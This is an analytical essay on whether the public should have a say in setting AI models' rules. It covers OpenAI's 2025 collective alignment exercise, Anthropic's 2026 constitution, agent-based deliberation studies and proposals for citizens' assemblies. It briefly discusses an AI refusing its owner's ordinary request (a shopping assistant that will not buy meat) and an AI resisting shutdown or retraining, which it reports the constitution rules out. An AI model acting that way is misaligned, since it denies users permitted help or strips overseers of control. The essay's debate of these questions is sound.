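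In 1989 the philosopher Joshua Cohen described a democracy in which citizens, not only their representatives, justify their common rules to each other as equals. Habermas thought this impossible for a whole society, and also undesirable, because democratic procedures depend on a social life that they should not regulate. In his two-track model, everyone can take part in informal public debate while a few people deliberate formally. Landemore doubts that the informal track can produce a fair agenda, because unregulated debate silences some people and reproduces inequalities of power.

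France's Great National Debate of 2019 shows how hard it is to have both. President Macron launched it in response to the Yellow Vest protests, and over two months about 500,000 people attended some 10,000 local meetings. The government's website collected 1.9 million contributions. Landemore estimates that only about 1.5% of the population took part directly. Most participants were self-selected, which left the working-class people who had started the protests badly underrepresented, and people using the website could not reply to each other.

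Landemore suggests enrolling people by lot in thousands of assemblies and repeatedly mixing their members, using AI to translate, check facts and group similar arguments. She thinks 10 to 15% of the population might be enough, or roughly 7 to 10 million people in France, though she admits the figure is somewhat arbitrary. She rejects the shortcut of having AI combine citizens' written opinions into a policy, which she knew DeepMind was exploring in 2022. This might show public opinion in far more detail than a poll, but she sees it as a possible starting point for deliberation, not a substitute for it.

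### AI agents in place of participants

A more recent study by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents that interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf. An agent could attend far more discussions than the person it represents has time for.

The researchers began with simulated people. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern groups of AI agents, the participants' agents agreed on a written policy at the earliest possible point every time, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with it. This is the weakness of agreed statements again, and Anthis and colleagues responded by making the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another. They measured how close the group's budget came to what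 each person had wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

Giving people equal numbers of agents did not give them an equal voice in the group's budget. Over 5,947 discussions, people got closer to the budget they wanted when they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative, or state their preferences in numbers. Speaking later also helped, as did having an agent that ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of four rival models.

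The researchers then recruited 746 Americans through an online survey platform. Each took part in three processes, in random order, on different AI safety topics. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, their own agent took their place, and in the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget. On a ten-point scale, they rated these processes 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 on average.

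Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure matches the questionnaire that people filled in after each process, but the effects reported for the direct comparison imply about 58%, and those for ratings during the discussion imply about 40%. The remaining difference in perceived fairness between agents and direct participation was not statistically significant. Participants also changed their own budgets slightly more when they spoke for themselves, by 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9.

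The experiment did not test mass participation. Each discussion included at most one human, so nobody deliberated with another person. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a human discussion they had not experienced. Agents would clearly save time, but people who are absent while their agents argue lose the chance to reconsider their views, a risk the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also suggest that agents could discuss confidential information that companies cannot share with the public. This might lead to better-informed decisions, but people would have to accept rules without being allowed to see the reasons for them, which is hard to reconcile with public deliberation.

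The fairness scores are evidence of perceived legitimacy, and other work indicates that this can rise without participants gaining any power. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, ran an experiment with 181 people on employment policies such as the minimum wage. After voting, some of them explored a display of other participants' views and recorded experiences. They rated the decisions as more legitimate than people who had not seen the display did, even though everyone in the study encountered decisions they had opposed. Helping people accept a fair defeat is valuable, but the same display could also make an unfair decision more acceptable. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it, and their results do not support a stronger claim.

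### The comparison with experts

Even a process that met all of Habermas's conditions would need some advantage over asking people who have thought hard about ethics. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that defenders of democratic alignment have not yet shown what that advantage is.

The public might make better decisions. People often know their own interests, and under Condorcet's jury theorem a large majority is almost certain to be right if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. But these assumptions rarely hold, and the theorem could also support relying on a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which is in tension with the usual argument for democratic alignment, which is that reasonable people disagree deeply about values and nobody can prove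 who is correct.

Democratic input might instead be needed to prevent illegitimate coercion. Steingrüber and Baum think defenders of this view must show that a model's rules can coerce its users, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that experts could not solve the problem otherwise. They imagine a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its owner can easily use a different assistant or go to the shop, the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket. It becomes coercive if everyone has to shop through that assistant. Experts could avoid the problem by ensuring people always have a choice of differently aligned systems.

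The third claim also has difficulties. Any democratic procedure relies on values such as equality, which some of the people affected may reject, and a deeply divided public may agree on too little to guide a model. Anthropic's public constitution, for example, left out the questions on which its two groups of participants disagreed. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgment and public participation, with safeguards against monopoly.

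Landemore's account suggests another answer, that people have a right to understand the reasons for the rules that apply to them. Experts could partly meet this demand by publishing their reasons, but people who found those reasons unconvincing would still have no say. A company that rejects public control also does not necessarily put experts in charge. Its managers may have no special knowledge of ethics, and they have revenue to consider, so the case for letting experts decide does not by itself justify letting managers decide.

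## Who is consulted and who has the final say, 2025–2026

In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a public-input exercise. It went beyond the 2023 experiments because the participants lived in many countries and the company promised to change its Model Spec, the rulebook for its models, in response to them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes greater legitimacy in how the company shapes its models as a key goal. It is therefore fair to judge the exercise by whether it gave OpenAI a better right to set the rules, as well as by whether it improved them.

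### From survey answers to rules

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the US, and the rest in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Everyone had to be able to read English, though they could write their comments in their native language. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts rather than the Model Spec itself. OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best response. Participants saw four answers to each prompt, one from OpenAI's GPT-4o and three that the company had generated to cover a range of realistic opinions. They ranked the answers, explained their ranking, scored a list of criteria and wrote criteria of their own.

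OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same four answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI concluded that people largely agreed with the Spec, but the 80% figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, as its remarks on pairwise preferences suggest, a random ranking would have scored 50%, so 80% is well above chance. However, the model that ranked the answers had already been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced the rankings. The model might have ranked the answers much as people do whatever the Spec contained. Running the same model without the Spec would help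 to show how much of the agreement came from the document.

The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's choices closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed, but no researcher could read comments from a million people.

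OpenAI's internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and practical limits. The company adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the changes included new guidelines on political content. OpenAI's explanation of its caution suggests that targeted political persuasion and erotica were the hardest cases. The company worried that permissive rules could enable mass manipulation, and it noted that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot.

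These are reasonable worries. Someone comparing four answers to a single prompt can't see what happens when millions of people send similar prompts. A minipublic could have heard evidence about this before making a recommendation, but OpenAI collected individual preferences and left its own staff to weigh the wider consequences.

Participants also had the least influence over the most powerful rules. The Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, and OpenAI's own platform-level rules override what developers and users ask for. OpenAI wrote that it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranked rules, especially platform-level ones. There may be good safety reasons for this. But users can often adjust a default they dislike, while nobody outside the company can adjust a platform-level rule, so OpenAI most needs some authority beyond its own for platform-level rules.

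The participants never checked the final proposals. OpenAI lists this as a limitation and concedes that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy". Sending the draft rules back to the participants would have shown whether they recognised their own views, even if OpenAI had kept the right to overrule them. The exercise informed a decision that remained the company's, which is level 1 on the Democracy Levels scale. In its account of its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI describes collective alignment as helping "to keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, but a survey does very little of that when its sponsor chooses the prompts and reviews the results.

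### What a sample of 1,000 can represent

One might object that 1,000 people are too few to speak for everyone who uses a chatbot, and OpenAI itself calls the sample small relative to the world's population. Statistically, this is a weak objection. For a random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error on a result near 50% is about

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. The size of the population matters only when the sample is a substantial fraction of it, so the same sample size would describe eight billion people about as accurately as a city of one million.

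The sample size becomes a problem when we look at countries separately. A third of the participants were in the US, which left about 667 across the other 18 countries, or 37 each on average. A random sample of 37 has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so if 60% of 37 Kenyans favoured a rule, the true figure for Kenya could be anywhere from about 44% to 76%. The results from two such countries would have to differ by roughly 23 points before we could be confident that the countries differed. An exercise of this size could find rules that are popular overall, but it would miss many disagreements between countries.

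Neither margin applies to OpenAI's exercise, because the sample was not random. Suppose 20% of a hypothetical chatbot's users read English, 70% of them favour a rule, and 40% of the other users do. True support is then 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%. A survey restricted to English readers would find about 70% support, and recruiting a million more of them would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 46%. A third of OpenAI's participants were from the US, which has about 4% of the world's population. OpenAI could correct for that by giving Americans less weight, but weighting cannot recover the views of people it excluded.

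Better selection would fix this, at some expense, but it would not solve the problem of authorisation. A perfect poll taken the day before an election does not entitle the leading candidate to take office, because voters have only stated a preference and have not yet chosen anyone. Similarly, an accurate survey of the world's chatbot users would show OpenAI which rules they like but would not give it the right to choose the rules for them. Selection and authorisation are both more serious objections than the number of participants.

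### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution for Claude that explains the company's reasons as well as its rules. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls it the most sophisticated document of its kind and does not accuse its writers of bad faith. He objects that Anthropic has been open about its intentions but has no democratic authority for them, writing that "publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to those it governs."

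Abiri is especially frustrated because Anthropic had already tried a more democratic approach, a 2023 experiment with a public constitution. The new constitution does not mention the experiment, and Abiri concludes that the company "ignored the evidence". He is right that the public did not write or approve the new text, but he overstates how decisive the experiment was. He treats the "roughly 50% overlap" between the public's principles and Anthropic's as 50% divergence, although the figure only counted matching topics.

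His claim that the constitution incorporates none of the experiment's lessons is also too strong, or at least hard to establish. The public had put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and the new constitution includes a principle that Claude should draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. Anthropic may have reached this principle independently, in which case the public got some of what it wanted without influencing the result.

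Abiri reads the constitution as placing Anthropic "above everyone", which is accurate about oversight but too simple about obedience. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, explained the difference in a March 2026 talk at Yale Law School, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. Claude may refuse an order from Anthropic that it finds seriously wrong, as a worker can refuse to take part in something, but it should not resist a legitimate decision by the company to shut it down or retrain it. In the constitution, Anthropic bases this final say on current laws and norms, which make it the party responsible for Claude, and not on any special wisdom. Habermas's theory leaves this argument from law open to companies.

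Anthropic states in the constitution that some specialised models fall outside its scope, and told *Time* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri goes further than these statements when he claims that the constitution does not govern military models at all, but his broader point still holds. In February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The limits it defended were in its contract, so the public might have had no say over this use even if it had written the whole constitution.

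In this dispute, the company wanted stricter limits than an elected administration did, which complicates the case for simply handing control to governments. Abiri replies that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should determine whether AI may identify bombing targets, so that the outcome does not depend on one chief executive's moral fortitude.

His most ambitious claim is that such a thorough document discourages democratic debate by making open questions look settled. He gives little evidence for this, and his own essay shows that a published text can provoke debate. Carlsmith expects publication to help the public, because people would notice and could protest if Anthropic replaced the constitution with an instruction to do whatever its chief executive wanted. However, he admits that the protest might achieve nothing, that a company could conceal the change, and that the text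 relies so heavily on judgment that it often does not reveal what Claude will do. An article in Lawfare adds that no independent body resolves disputes about what an AI constitution means, whereas courts do this for legal constitutions.

Anthropic also sought feedback from people in several fields while writing the constitution. In May 2026, its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hoped these talks "might inform" the constitution, Claude's training and which behaviours the company tests. One conversation, about how a mentor can act as an external conscience, led researchers to give Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. With the tool, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests, though Anthropic had not yet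 worked out how much of the effect came from the reminder rather than the pause to use it.

This is good evidence that outsiders can improve a model, but it has little bearing on Anthropic's right to decide. Anthropic chose whom to invite and what to do with their advice, and it did not present the talks as democratic authorisation.

Carlsmith is sceptical of consultation, although he works at an AI company. He would like users to be able to adjust a model, companies to ask for outside input, and competitors to offer different constitutions, but he doubts that three or four leading companies give people much choice. He thinks of democratic oversight mainly as oversight by elected governments, which he considers a much better expression of the democratic will than a focus group. He adds that even full US involvement would not be enough, because the people affected live all over the world.

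### Proposals to move authority outside the company

Several writers have proposed public bodies that would take some of these decisions away from companies. The proposals differ mostly in who would take part and why a company would have to listen.

| Proposal | Convener | People represented | Source of bindingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abiri's Public Constitutional AI | Public institutions, in a form he leaves open | Democratic publics, with no fixed boundary | Possibly a legal duty to train models on the result |
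| Frazier's People's AI Constitution Council | The US government, by implication | 100 randomly selected Americans | Access to federal contracts |
| Landemore and Tang's citizens' assembly | Independent of AI companies and national governments | A cross-section of humanity | Trust among rivals that the others will comply |

Abiri wants the public to take part directly in drafting the constitutions that developers use in training. He suggests that public bodies might interpret the principles through concrete cases and regulators might require developers to follow them. This would be the most binding of the three proposals if a legislature enacted it. But Abiri also argues that AI governance lacks a political community with the authority to choose its principles, and a national legislature would provide one only for its own country. He presents the plan as one possible path and leaves the form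 of the institutions open.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of a hundred Americans who would attend three months of briefings on AI and then serve two-year terms. They would select three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would analyse the candidate constitutions, test models trained on them, and recall the council if a constitution became inadequate. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three selected constitutions.

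The government purchasing rule would give this council more leverage than a company's own panel has, and the petition route would reduce companies' control of the agenda. But a company could still submit its existing constitution, have the council select it, and change nothing. Frazier also expressly allows a company to sell a compliant model to the government and a different one to everyone else, though he expects large buyers to prefer the approved standard. He proposes the council partly because he thinks Congress is too slow and too distrusted to set AI values, but Congress or the president would presumably have to create the purchasing rule. People outside the US would have no seat on the council.

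The proposal with the widest membership is mainly about a different question, how fast companies should develop AI. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of the most powerful models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that agreement among executives will not end the race because each company and each government fears that the others will continue. They compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, and the rest then go hungry.

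As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company gains 4 if it and its rival both slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 3 if it races, whatever its rival does. If p is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4p on average, so it beats racing only when p is above 3/4. The company would therefore slow down without being forced to if it were confident enough that its rival would too. This is why Landemore and Tang ask for verification and for a witness that every side finds credible. They doubt that evaluators engaged by the companies, using risk thresholds the companies define, could reassure a competitor or a foreign government. An independent assembly is meant to be more credible.

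If a company would rather win the race than share a safe slowdown, confidence that its rival will slow down makes racing more attractive, and an assembly with no power of enforcement could not stop it. Independence from governments helps with trust but leaves the assembly without their power to compel. Its members would also lack authorisation from the billions of people they resembled, unless those people could approve the process. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes a fuller process, with meetings in as many countries as possible, a global assembly and ideally local referendums. That might come closer to authorisation, but the article warns that there may not be enough time.

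### What company leaders said about democratic authority

Amodei has conceded part of the critics' case. In a *60 Minutes* broadcast in November 2025, an interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman to make such decisions, and Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and called for regulation (Fortune, 2025).

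Anthropic's CEO returned to the subject on 25 November 2026, after Axios reported that some people at the company thought sufficiently advanced AI might eventually take over some decisions from humans. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him saying that AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice legitimacy for efficiency or security. Five days later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which begins from the belief that AI should empower people and leave humanity in control. Human control over AI is different from public control over AI companies, because an AI system that obeyed only a company's executives would be under human control even though most people had no control over it.

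The journalist Garrison Lovely replied to Amodei within hours. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, cites Amodei's remarks from earlier in the year about putting the principle into practice. In February, Amodei suggested that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, but said he "wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow". In September, asked whether he would give the technology to the government, he spoke of oversight or "joint governance" by several elected governments, which he said would take years. He was unsure about handing anything over, and worried that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company.

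Both of Amodei's reasons are somewhat persuasive, and the Pentagon dispute supports the second. But Lovely notes that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If both of his estimates are right, companies will make the most important decisions before the democratic arrangements exist. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and describes steps that Anthropic is already taking voluntarily. Those steps may be worthwhile, but Anthropic can drop them whenever it chooses unless a legislature makes them law.

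Lovely's main objection is that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all, whereas companies ask people only how they would adjust it. He is confident that the public would vote against a technology designed to replace its labour, though he offers no evidence for this. His objection does not depend on that prediction, because even a public that would have voted in favour has not had the chance to vote.
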